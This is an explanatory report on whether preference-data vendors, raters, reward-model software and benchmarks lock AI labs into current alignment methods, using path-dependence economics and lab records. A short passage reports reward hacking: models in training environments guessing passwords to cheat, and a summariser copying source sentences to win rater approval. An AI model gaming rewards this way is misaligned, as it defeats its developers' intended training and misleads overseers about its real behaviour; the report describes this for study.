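# Do data-labelling and evaluation infrastructure lock AI labs in to their current alignment methods?

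## How are language models aligned today, and what equipment does it take?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a vast amount of writing. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion words and word fragments for the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any passage, but it doesn't respond to users in a consistent way. When given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions of the same kind.

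AI alignment, as labs use the term, means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) read the public documents behind six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba and found that all of them shared the broad aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Labs pursue these aims mainly in post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from bulk text. Post-training takes data, people, software and tests, and labs buy much of the data from outside companies. Because all of this costs money and takes practice to run well, it may keep labs on the methods they built it for.

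### From example answers to a reward model

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the recipe into three steps. In the first, instruction tuning, people write good answers to about 10,000 prompts and the model learns to imitate them. This teaches it the question-and-answer format and some basic skills.

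Imitation is slow to scale because someone has to write every example. Judging is easier than writing, and a person who couldn't write a decent poem can often tell which of two poems is better. The second step therefore collects preference data, which records which of two or more answers a rater judged better. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Anthropic's early raters chose between two replies during a live conversation and rated how strongly they preferred their choice on an eight-point scale, though the training used only which reply they chose.

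Even a hundred thousand such verdicts cannot steer training directly, since the model will go on to produce answers that no rater has seen. So the lab trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Almost everyone fits that number, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the course that accompanies the book, with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

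P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. With a difference of 3 the chance rises to 95%, and with no difference it is 50%. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward has no meaning on its own, only in relation to the rewards of other answers to that prompt.

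During training, the lab knows which answer the rater chose and adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives that answer a higher probability. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the rewards much more than an expected one.

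As Lambert points out, the formula combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length into one number, along with whatever the wording of the task encouraged the rater to favour.

### Training against the reward

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Formally, the lab looks for the model π that maximises

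E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and π₀ is the model at the start of this step. The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the model's answers. The second term penalises drift. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Labs need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so a model trained only to maximise the score will learn to produce high-scoring answers that people find bad.

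The objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution to analyse what models learn from preference data. Suppose the starting model produces the same two answers equally often, and the rewards are 2 for A and 1 for the other. With β at 1, the trained model prefers A by about 2.7 to 1. If the lab sets β to 0.2 and keeps the same ratings, the model prefers A by about 148 to 1.

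Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is this procedure with a reward model built from human preference data. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI model's judgements instead. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles once, and a model then rates answers against them. AI raters cost less than human ones, but according to *Training Pipeline*, a set of teaching slides from Calvin University, the trained model inherits their biases.

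Some labs leave out the separate reward model that RLHF requires. Direct preference optimization, which Chalkidis found in the documents for Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2, trains the language model directly on the comparison pairs. This method still needs preference data, so a lab can drop one part of the pipeline and keep another.

### Where else the reward can come from

The objective does not require r to come from human comparisons, and by 2026 much of it does not. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the reward model. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs its code against a set of tests, and sets r accordingly. Tülu 3, a 2024 model whose developers published the full training recipe, combines these methods. Its training used about a million example answers, most of them machine-written,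 then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts.

Many tasks have no answer key. For these, labs increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or an AI judge uses to score an answer. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for telling the user to seek urgent care, three for asking how long the pain has lasted and two for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns seven out of ten. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Labs also combine scoring methods. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports that describe using rubrics, AI judges and programmed checks in large-scale training.

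DeepSeek's published methods depart further than most from the conventional reward model, which returns only a number. DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* reports replacing the conventional model with a generative reward model, which reasons in text before it scores an answer with the help of rubrics. The same network produces and judges the answers, and DeepSeek trains both abilities together. The company reports better performance with only a minimal set of human annotations.

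Agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, also need RL environments to practise in. These are simulated settings, such as a code repository or a desktop computer, where the model acts and a grader scores the outcome. Labs have to maintain these environments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes computer-use tasks that opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. When Anthropic audited all its computer-use environments, it found that around half either encouraged such cheating or made it possible, and it removed them from future runs until it could improve them. Some had passed their checks because Anthropic had tested them with older models that were too weak to find ways to cheat.

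Recipes have also become more varied. Several labs now train separate specialists, each on its own kind of task, and then train a final model to learn all their skills. DeepSeek V4 drew on more than ten specialists and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on nine, by Lambert's count. Other labs order the training stages differently.

### The equipment and where it enters

Four kinds of equipment support this work, and each enters the pipeline at a different point.

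Data vendors are companies that recruit workers to produce a lab's data, agree written instructions with the lab and deliver the results in batches. They can supply the example answers for the first step and the comparisons for the second, and now environments as well.

Rater workforces are the people who compare answers to train the reward model and later probe the finished model for faults. They may be engaged by a vendor or hired directly by the lab. Anthropic lists three jobs for the workers it reaches through data platforms: selecting preferred answers, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour.

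Reward-model software connects the data to the training. It turns comparisons into a reward model, runs that model fast enough to score answers as the language model writes them, and feeds the scores to the training algorithm. In newer pipelines, an AI judge with a rubric or a program that checks answers does the scoring instead. In Lambert's judgement, reinforcement learning needs a far larger investment in infrastructure than instruction tuning or direct preference optimization, and labs make it because the results are better.

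After each round of training, a team runs benchmarks, which are standard tests that give models comparable scores. The team uses the scores to decide which version of the model to keep and whether the latest batch of data helped. Some benchmarks have answer keys. Others work like the preference step, such as Arena, a public website where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for one.

Preference data works best when it is on-policy, meaning that raters judged answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. Models write differently, so a reward model trained on one model's answers is less reliable on another's. A lab therefore collects new comparisons as its model changes, and Lambert notes that data often goes stale before anyone can use it if it doesn't fit smoothly into a working pipeline.

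### Three methods that need other inputs

Researchers have proposed several ways to supervise models that ask for something this equipment was not designed to deliver.

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning instead of scoring only the result, as outcome supervision does. It requires answers that can be split into steps and a judgment of each step, whereas a comparison gives one judgment of the whole answer.

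In debate, models argue against each other before a weaker judge, human or AI, whose decision serves as a training signal or a means of oversight. Debate needs a capable opponent, rules for the exchange and judges who can weigh competing arguments, none of which a set of finished answers collected for comparison provides.

An interpretability-based signal comes from a model's internal activity instead of its output. Bhalla and colleagues describe one form in which the lab changes the reward from r to r − λs, where s is a detector's score for an unwanted trait such as flattery and λ sets the strength of the correction. This requires access to the model's internals and a detector that tracks the trait reliably, neither of which a rater's choice between two texts provides.

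All three could in principle run on much of the machinery that labs already own. The training objective accepts any reward, and the subtraction above changes nothing else in it. Debate fits least well because standard RLHF treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, though labs that train agents have already had to move beyond that. If existing equipment does hold these methods back, the more likely causes are the supply of judgements, the software and skills built around scoring whole answers, and the tests labs use to measure success. This is inferred from how the pipeline works rather than measured.

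### The claim, and how little labs disclose

This report examines whether vendors, raters, reward-model software and benchmarks together make labs slower to adopt process supervision, debate and interpretability-based signals than they would be if they were starting from scratch. Another possible explanation is that these alternatives work less well or cost more, regardless of what infrastructure a lab already has. The two explanations are harder to tell apart because labs publish little about their current methods.

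Chalkidis checked the documents of each model family against ten questions, such as who the raters were and how the company used their judgements, and graded the answers from 0 to 4. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's documents for their early models, from 2022 and 2023, contained good answers. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4, both from 2025, do not mention whether or how the companies used human data. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 covers post-training in a single sentence in its account of the training process. Its list of jobs for paid workers confirms that people still compare answers for the company, but not how much their comparisons count relative to AI feedback. Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data "unknown" for the latest models in general.

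Commercial secrecy is one reason for the silence. Chalkidis suggests others: developers' attention has moved to reasoning and agents, there may be nothing new to report about human feedback, or AI feedback may have taken over much of its role. A human-feedback process that has not changed in years is what outsiders would see if a lab were locked in. But a lab that has already handed most of the judging to AI models has shown that it can replace one of the largest parts of its equipment.

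## What would show that a lab is locked in to a method?

A lab that keeps the same alignment method for years may be locked in, or it may have found nothing better. Economists have argued since the 1980s over how to tell such cases apart, mostly using keyboards, railways and video recorders as examples. They now have a fairly exact idea of what lock-in is, but they agree on very few examples of it.

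### Three conditions for path dependence

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the course of past events as well as on present costs and preferences. The best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985) describes in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, who built an early typewriter, arrived at something close to QWERTY while trying to stop the typebars from jamming. Other designs soon avoided the jamming, and one rival keyboard put the ten most useful letters in a single row. QWERTY still became the standard, although the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines in 1880. David attributed this to three conditions that appeared with touch typing, which typists learned on QWERTY machines from the start.

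One sign of lock-in is that parts have to fit together. A typewriter is of little use to an office whose typists know a different layout. Railway track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to match the parts still in use. The economic historian Puffert points out that this is partly why the standard gauge has lasted longer than all the equipment first built for it. In a lab, the raters' comparisons have to fit the reward model, and the reward model has to fit the training code.

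Another condition is that returns grow with use. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy the machines. Similarly, a data vendor probably makes fewer mistakes on its eleventh batch of comparisons than on its first.

David's remaining condition is investment that is hard to reverse. In the typewriter case, manufacturers could change the keys cheaply but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. If labs work the same way, they will tend to reshape a new method to suit the skills their staff already have. This is a prediction from theory, and no one has measured it.

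### How a small lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, built a simple model of increasing returns. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses method A or method B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each method becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

Suppose a buyer gets 10 from the preferred method and 8 from the other, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of the method chosen. One possible order of arrival goes like this:

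| Arrival | Prefers | Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 | B |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 | 11 | 9 | A |
| 4 | A | 2 | 1 | 12 | 9 | A |
| 5 | A | 3 | 1 | 13 | 9 | A |
| 6 | B | 4 | 1 | 12 | 11 | A |
| 7 | B | 5 | 1 | 13 | 11 | A |

The sixth buyer prefers B but chooses A, because A's lead of three outweighs a preference worth two. From then on everyone chooses A, and each choice adds to the lead. A subsidy for B of slightly more than 1 would have been enough to make the sixth buyer choose B, but by the tenth buyer it would have to exceed 5.

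A won the market only because a run of buyers who happened to prefer it arrived early. With a different run, B would have won. With these numbers, one side gains a decisive lead after nine arrivals on average. If each adopter added only 0.1 to the payoff, the lead would have to exceed 20, which would take about 440 arrivals. When returns to adoption are weak, lock-in takes a long time and may never happen. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, noted that two methods can share the market if the gains from further use run out.

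Neither method is better overall in this example, but in Arthur's other example adopters settle on the one that is worse in the long run. All the adopters have the same preferences. Method A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B is worth 4 at first and gains 3 for every ten. The first adopter chooses A because it is worth more at the time, and so does everyone after. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number. Alignment methods could easily follow this pattern, since a lab compares a technique it has refined over several model generations with one it has barely tried.

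In Arthur's model, buyers cannot wait, and nobody owns or promotes either method. A lab, however, chooses again with each new AI model, can order all its teams to switch together, and can fund a method through poor early years if it expects good results later. Arthur's model therefore describes the field as a whole, where labs share vendors, software and a pool of trained staff, better than it describes any single lab.

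### Could anyone have fixed the mistake?

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) objects that economists were using one term for three different situations, which it calls degrees of path dependence. Each degree has a counterpart in an AI lab.

- First degree: an early choice lasts, but does no harm. A lab picks one of two equally good software systems and keeps it for years.
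- Second degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known. A lab builds its pipeline on the best information it has, then learns that another method would have served it better. Changing now would cost more than it would bring in.
- Third degree: a better path was known and feasible, then or now, and the lab did not take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only the third is an error that someone could have remedied, and that nobody had convincingly documented a case of it in a market. They expected this because anyone who knows that B will end up better can profit by getting people to adopt it, for instance by selling it below cost to early buyers and recovering the loss later. Their main evidence was the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS tapes ran longer, which customers could see was an advantage, and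 by mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one.

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed David's account of the keyboard. He had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. They found those experiments dubious and, according to Puffert, cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than two to six per cent. Puffert reports another expert estimate of about ten per cent, but accepts that the cost of switching would exceed the gain.

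David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that the third degree was almost empty by definition. It requires everyone to know that a move would leave them better off after paying every cost of moving, and yet to stay put. Rational people would not do that for long, so examples are "as scarce as hens' teeth". David used lock-in more broadly, to mean a stable position, good or bad, that a system will not leave without a shock from outside. On this view, if a more careful choice at the start would have avoided the cost of escape, that cost is part of the damage even when nobody now finds it worth paying. David's practical advice was to delay commitments that are hard to undo until more is known.

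Puffert's example of British coal wagons falls between the two positions. The railways hauled coal in very small wagons until the mid-twentieth century. By one historian's estimate, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and returned about 24 per cent a year to society. But collieries owned many of the wagons, the rules protected wagon owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons disappeared only after the state nationalised the railways and the coal industry. Divided ownership was as much an obstacle as old equipment. A lab has less of this problem internally, but it doesn't own its vendors.

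David has the stronger argument about definitions, and Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger one about evidence. Both second-degree and third-degree path dependence matter for AI alignment, because in either case the public gets models trained with an older method. A lab that is making an error needs better judgement, while a lab that is choosing sensibly among poor options needs an easier way to switch.

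### What belongs in the sum

Telling those two labs apart takes some arithmetic. Suppose a lab has spent $200 million over the years on a pipeline for preference data. A new method would improve each future model by an amount that the lab values at $15 million. Converting would cost $40 million, which covers new software, new data, training for staff and the work lost while both systems run side by side. The figures are invented, but the rule is general. The lab should switch if

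N × g > C

where N is the number of model generations that would benefit, g is the expected gain from each and C is the cost of conversion. With four generations to go, the gain is $60 million and the lab should switch. With two it is $30 million and the lab should stay. The $200 million appears in neither sum, because the lab cannot get it back whatever it decides. That money is a sunk cost, and the $40 million is a switching cost. A stricter version of the rule, given in the notes *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, counts later gains for less. At a discount of ten per cent per generation, the four gains are worth about $48 million, which is still enough.

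Doubt about whether the new method will work changes the answer more than discounting does. If the lab gives the method only a 60 per cent chance of working, the expected gain over four generations falls from $60 million to $36 million, which no longer covers the cost of a full conversion. If a $5 million trial would settle whether the method works, the lab can run the trial and convert only if it succeeds. The lab then comes out $7 million ahead on average (60 per cent of the $20 million net gain, less the cost of the trial). So declining to convert may be sensible, but refusing to run a cheap trial is harder to defend.

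A new lab with no pipeline might have to pay $30 million to build one for the old method or $40 million to build one for the new method. The better method would then cost it only $10 million more, which it would recover in one generation. The established lab would need three generations to recover its $40 million. If both labs expect the method to be useful for two generations, the new lab adopts it and the established lab doesn't, and neither is making a mistake. They choose differently because the established lab already has a working pipeline, and they would do so whether that pipeline had cost $20 million or $2 billion.

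Puffert calls dependence on durable equipment the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. A lab that has to rebuild its pipeline anyway faces the same choice of method as a newcomer. Preference data goes stale quickly, so a lab's stock of it should do less to keep the lab on its current method than its software and skills do.

Past spending can still affect the decision in other ways. A contract may oblige the lab to buy a minimum amount of data next year, and whatever the lab would owe after cancelling belongs in C. Staff who have spent years learning how reward models go wrong will work more slowly on a method whose failures they don't yet recognise, and that lost time is also a real switching cost that belongs in C. Budgets and pride can keep a lab on its old method even when the calculation favours switching, which would make them causes of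 third-degree error. If a lab sets each team's budget by what the team spent last year, the old method is funded automatically, while a team working on the new one has to request money. A manager who argued for the old pipeline may also go on defending it because a change would look like an admission of error. David accused fellow economists of a similar reluctance to give up tools that had taken them years to master. All four effects are plausible in any large company, but the case for them in AI labs rests on theory.

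### Precedents in machine learning

Researchers have already made similar arguments about machine learning as a whole. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined that term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are the usual example. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) recount in *A narrowing of AI research?* that many of the key concepts date from the 1950s and 1980s but succeeded on a large scale only in the 2010s, helped by graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about current chips. Designers increasingly build them for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, which could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in stages.

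Taken literally, the hardware lottery has little bearing on the choice between RLHF and its rivals, since all of them train the same kind of model on the same chips. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) make a more relevant argument, that leaving neural networks would be extremely hard because researchers have put years into the software, their own intuitions about what works, and a literature far larger than any other in the field. Each decision to stay makes it easier to stay the next time. They also show how this distorts comparisons. Transformers had overtaken convolutional networks, an older design, at recognising images. When researchers gave convolutional networks some of the same engineering refinements, they became competitive again on large image datasets, so part of the transformers' advantage had come from the extra work put into them.

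The same history is also evidence against lock-in. Transformers displaced older designs in both language and vision, even though researchers had years of experience with those designs. This was possible partly because transformers ran on much of the existing software and hardware. A field can abandon a method quickly when the replacement uses the same tools.

The only large measurement comes from Klinger and colleagues, who gathered 1.84 million articles posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020, picked out those on AI, and identified each paper's topics with software that groups related words. They then measured how evenly the papers were spread over topics and how much the topics differed. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017, so the "narrowing" in the paper's title is closer to a plateau. On every measure, samples of papers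 with company authors were less diverse than samples without them.

The contrast weakened when the team compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each one published. Companies still tended to be narrower, but in most versions of the analysis the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Some of the narrowest organisations were leading universities such as MIT and Stanford. The data also stop before InstructGPT and count research topics, not the methods that labs use in training. A plateau could equally mean that researchers are locked in to deep learning or that they keep using it because it works.

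### Four tests

Anyone who claims that existing infrastructure is slowing process supervision, debate or interpretability-based signals has to rule out that second explanation. Four tests help to distinguish the two explanations.

To show that a lab is locked in, the alternative has to work better than the current method at equal cost. Otherwise, lock-in isn't needed to explain why the lab hasn't switched. This test is hard to apply because the current method has had years of refinement and the alternative has not. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to know whether the alternative is better is to invest as much in it. Liebowitz and Margolis object to arguments of this kind because nobody can prove or refute a claim about what we would know if we had spent the money differently. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the alternative does better in trials of similar size, and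 whether its results improve as researchers put more into it.

Lock-in also depends on whether the lab can use its old infrastructure for the new method. If the same raters, software and benchmarks will work with small changes, then C is low and the infrastructure cannot be what is holding the lab back. C is much higher if the lab would need different workers, new training code and new measures of success. It would also be harder to estimate if the benchmarks were shaped by the old method, since they might understate what the new one achieves.

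If existing equipment locks labs in, labs with little of it should adopt a better method sooner. This is the most direct test because it makes the same comparison as the worked example. Real newcomers are not fully independent of established labs, since they hire from them, buy from the same vendors and often copy published recipes. If newer labs make the same choices as older ones, the equipment inside any one lab is probably not the cause, though the whole field could still be locked in.

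A lab may also be slow to adopt a new method because the method needs too much computing power, the research is unfinished, or customers don't reward the kind of improvement it brings. These problems would slow a lab with no existing labelling or evaluation infrastructure too, so the infrastructure is responsible only for the delay that remains after accounting for them.

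## What does buying preference data commit a lab to?

A lab that buys preference data might find it hard to stop because it has signed a contract, has built up a valuable stock of labels, or has staff whose routines suit only comparisons. Labs rarely describe these purchases. The fullest public account comes from Nathan Lambert, who bought data at the AI company Hugging Face and later worked at the Allen Institute for AI. His textbook chapter *Preference Data* presents a six-week contract as typical. Much of the chapter's wording comes from a post in the newsletter Interconnects, *Futures of the data foundry business model*, where the six-week contract is the one his own team signed, so the two texts count as one source.

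### One purchase, step by step

A lab new to buying preference data may have to wait for a vendor, because vendors can organise only so many good raters and, according to Lambert, favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. Vendors often discount the first batches, in Lambert's words "to get training teams hooked". These discounts are weak evidence of lock-in, since Liebowitz and Margolis expected sellers of better products to offer them too. A discount makes it harder to stop buying only if the lab uses the discounted batches to build things it can't use elsewhere.

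The default terms of a data contract often forbid the buyer to release the data openly. This mainly affects other labs, which have to buy their own comparisons, and outside researchers, who can't examine the data. It doesn't stop the buyer from changing methods. In 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data and explained how they collected it. The terms can evidently vary, since Hugging Face published No Robots, a set of human-written answers it had commissioned. Lambert also describes vendors that delivered the promised data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

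A lab buying preference data agrees with the vendor on long instructions for the raters, which set priorities and cover corner cases. The lab also has to reserve the raters' time. For mathematics and programming, it must do this weeks ahead, because vendors schedule their workers much as labs schedule jobs on their computing clusters. The lab can't always postpone the work if it realises that a model due next month would give the raters better answers to compare.

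The data arrives in weekly batches, which get larger towards the end. A contract worth about $500,000, which Lambert counts as small, might run for six weeks. The lab and the vendor spend the first weeks sorting out what the lab wants, and the lab expects to throw away a larger share of those batches than of later ones. By week four or five, it hopes to see the data improving its model. The training code, the tests and the plan for using the data must therefore be ready before the first batch arrives, or the lab can't tell the vendor in time what to change.

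Lambert's team at Hugging Face wasn't ready when it bought human preference data for the first time, and it got no meaningful gains on its tests. In the last weeks of collection, the team had to keep gathering comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in.

OpenAI had already decided to collect preference data in batches after its work on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In that project, raters from the vendor Scale AI judged the newest version of a model while it was still training. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and by the time Scale spotted a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. The researchers also missed a larger problem. Raters could work quickly by checking mainly whether a summary copied its source, so the model learned to copy, and on news articles it copied whole sentences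 98 per cent of the time.

A contract like Lambert's commits a lab to little, legally or financially. It ends after six weeks and costs much less than the $10–20 million or more that Lambert estimated Meta had spent on preference data for Llama 3.1. That estimate, from Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, is based on the published figures for Llama 2 and on rumours.

### Why labels lose value as models change

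If raters compare answers from a weak model, many pairs will contain one sound answer and one with an obvious mistake, so the reward model learns to detect obvious mistakes. Training against the reward model then removes most of these mistakes. The improved model's answers differ in subtler ways, such as how well they choose an example, and the reward model was trained on few comparisons of that kind. It still scores every answer, and training pushes the model towards whatever the reward model overrates. On-policy data, meaning comparisons of the current model's answers, reduces this problem.

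Anthropic tested the effect directly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) by training two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first model's data compared answers from early models. Two-thirds of the second model's data came from improved systems, including models that had already been through RLHF. Raters clearly preferred the second model. Raters' choices also became harder to predict as the answers improved. A reward model trained on all the data correctly predicted their choices in 74 per cent of the oldest kind of comparison and 67 per cent of the newest.

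Old labels still have some value. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collection and training with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. They got the best results by training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. Much of the benefit came from having more data. When they kept the amount constant, a mixture of old and new comparisons did only slightly better than new ones alone, though the old ones did no harm. Their simulated rater applied the same standard in every round, which people may not do, so real labels could lose value faster.

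Meta's practice suggests that how quickly preference data becomes outdated depends on what it is used for. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data it had, but used mainly the latest batches for direct preference optimization of the language model.

Moving labels to an unrelated model seems to be harder. Lambert's team tried it at Hugging Face and failed, though only with data from a small contract. Reward models can also be hard to reuse. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that results can get significantly worse when the reward model and the model in training come from different base models. A lab that adopts a new base model may therefore have to rebuild its reward model, although it can try retraining on the old comparisons first.

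### Fourteen weeks of collection for Llama 2

The best published record of repeated buying dates from 2023. *Llama 2* lists the comparisons that Meta collected in 14 weekly batches, five of which appear here with running totals.

| Batch | Comparisons in the batch | Total so far | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 6% |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 20% |
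| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 45% |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 100% |

The last batch of Meta's preference data was 45 times the size of the first. Meta's researchers attributed the growth to hiring more raters and to raters working faster as they got used to the task. This is some evidence for the increasing returns that lock-in requires, although the batch sizes don't show how much each cause contributed. At the halfway point, Meta had only a fifth of its eventual data, so a lab that stopped a similar project then would avoid most of the expense if its contracts allowed it to.

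As the data came in, Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model. The researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round. But the final reward model for helpfulness still used every helpfulness comparison Meta had collected. It also used public datasets built from other models' answers, which did no visible harm.

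Meta had reason to keep buying preference data, because its reward models were still getting more accurate with each addition when collection ended. But raters increasingly found the two answers in a comparison almost equally good, and such judgments do little to improve a reward model. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs of similar quality, so it paid for some comparisons it didn't use.

### What the lab still has afterwards

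When a contract ends, the lab keeps more than the labels. The table groups what it keeps by whether it would still be useful with a new model and whether it would still be useful with a new alignment method. These groupings are inferences from how labs describe their work, because nobody has measured the value of these things after a switch.

| Asset | If the lab trains a new model | If the lab stops using comparisons |
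|---|---|---|
| Labels | Lose part of their value | Lose most of their value |
| Prompts | Remain useful, but the lab needs harder ones | Remain useful |
| Vendor relations | Remain useful | Remain useful if the vendor can find suitable workers |
| Quality control | Remains useful | Partly useful, since raters will make different mistakes |
| Rating interfaces | Remain useful | Need rebuilding |
| Rater guidelines | Need updating | Need rewriting, but some criteria survive |
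| Reward-model recipes | Remain useful | Useful only if the new method also trains a model on human verdicts |

Prompts are the clearest example of data that carries over from one training method to another. For Llama 3, Meta had its latest model write 10 to 30 new answers to each prompt its raters had worked on, then used the answers its reward model scored highest as examples to imitate. A mathematics question can be used for either RLVR or process supervision. Prompts are also fairly easy to replace. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their existing data and 369,000 written by a model, and found the two kinds about equally efficient for training. A lab would therefore gain little by staying with a method just to keep using its prompts.

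Meta also showed that a lab can shift its spending on annotators from one kind of data to another. While developing Llama 2, it stopped buying written answers after collecting 27,540, because the model's own answers were often as good, and put more of the effort into comparisons. Its researchers had found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models, and they checked 180 examples by hand. Such checks would help with any method that relies on paid judgements. Meta's experience does not show whether the same vendors can supply people to judge reasoning steps or debates.

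Interfaces and reward-model recipes are more specialised. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI chat characters. In Meta's comparison tasks, raters see a character's description, the conversation so far and alternative replies to rank. Meta then filters the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't just learn to favour replies that are long or full of emojis. That filter would be of little use to a lab judging single steps of a proof. The guidelines are less tied to comparisons. Meta kept changing its questions as new faults appeared, but it always asked whether a reply was a needless refusal or a stock phrase, and a lab could put either question straight into a rubric.

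### Stock or routine?

Preference labels go out of date, so the stock a lab has already bought is a weak reason to expect lock-in. The chat-character team produced 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks, and refreshed its training data throughout. A lab on such a schedule has to decide repeatedly whether to buy more comparisons, and each time it could spend the money on something else. If it did, it would lose whatever its older labels still contribute to the reward model, but it would have had to buy new ones anyway.

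The argument that routine locks labs in is stronger. In lecture slides, Lambert advises that even simple preference data needs a "robust, existing post-training recipe" to feed into. The same six weeks of data can improve an experienced lab's model and do nothing for a beginner's, as Hugging Face found. An experienced lab is a beginner again when it first buys a different kind of judgement, so its first attempt may fail from lack of practice and make a good method look bad.

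That risk makes trials less valuable. In the earlier example, a reliable $5 million trial left the invented lab $7 million ahead on average. If inexperience makes the trial miss a working method one time in three, the average gain falls to $3 million. If it misses a working method more than about 58 per cent of the time, the trial isn't worth running. This argument is theoretical, and Lambert's single failed purchase isn't enough to estimate how often such trials mislead.

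A lab may also keep buying comparisons because they work better than the alternatives it has tried. Meta's chat products gave it millions of real conversations, which showed whether users kept talking or gave a reply a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several such signals, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They used two of the signals, and only to help select training examples. They kept paid raters' preferences as the main reward because they could control the quality of that data. Meta's long experience with paid comparisons may have given them an advantage in this test.

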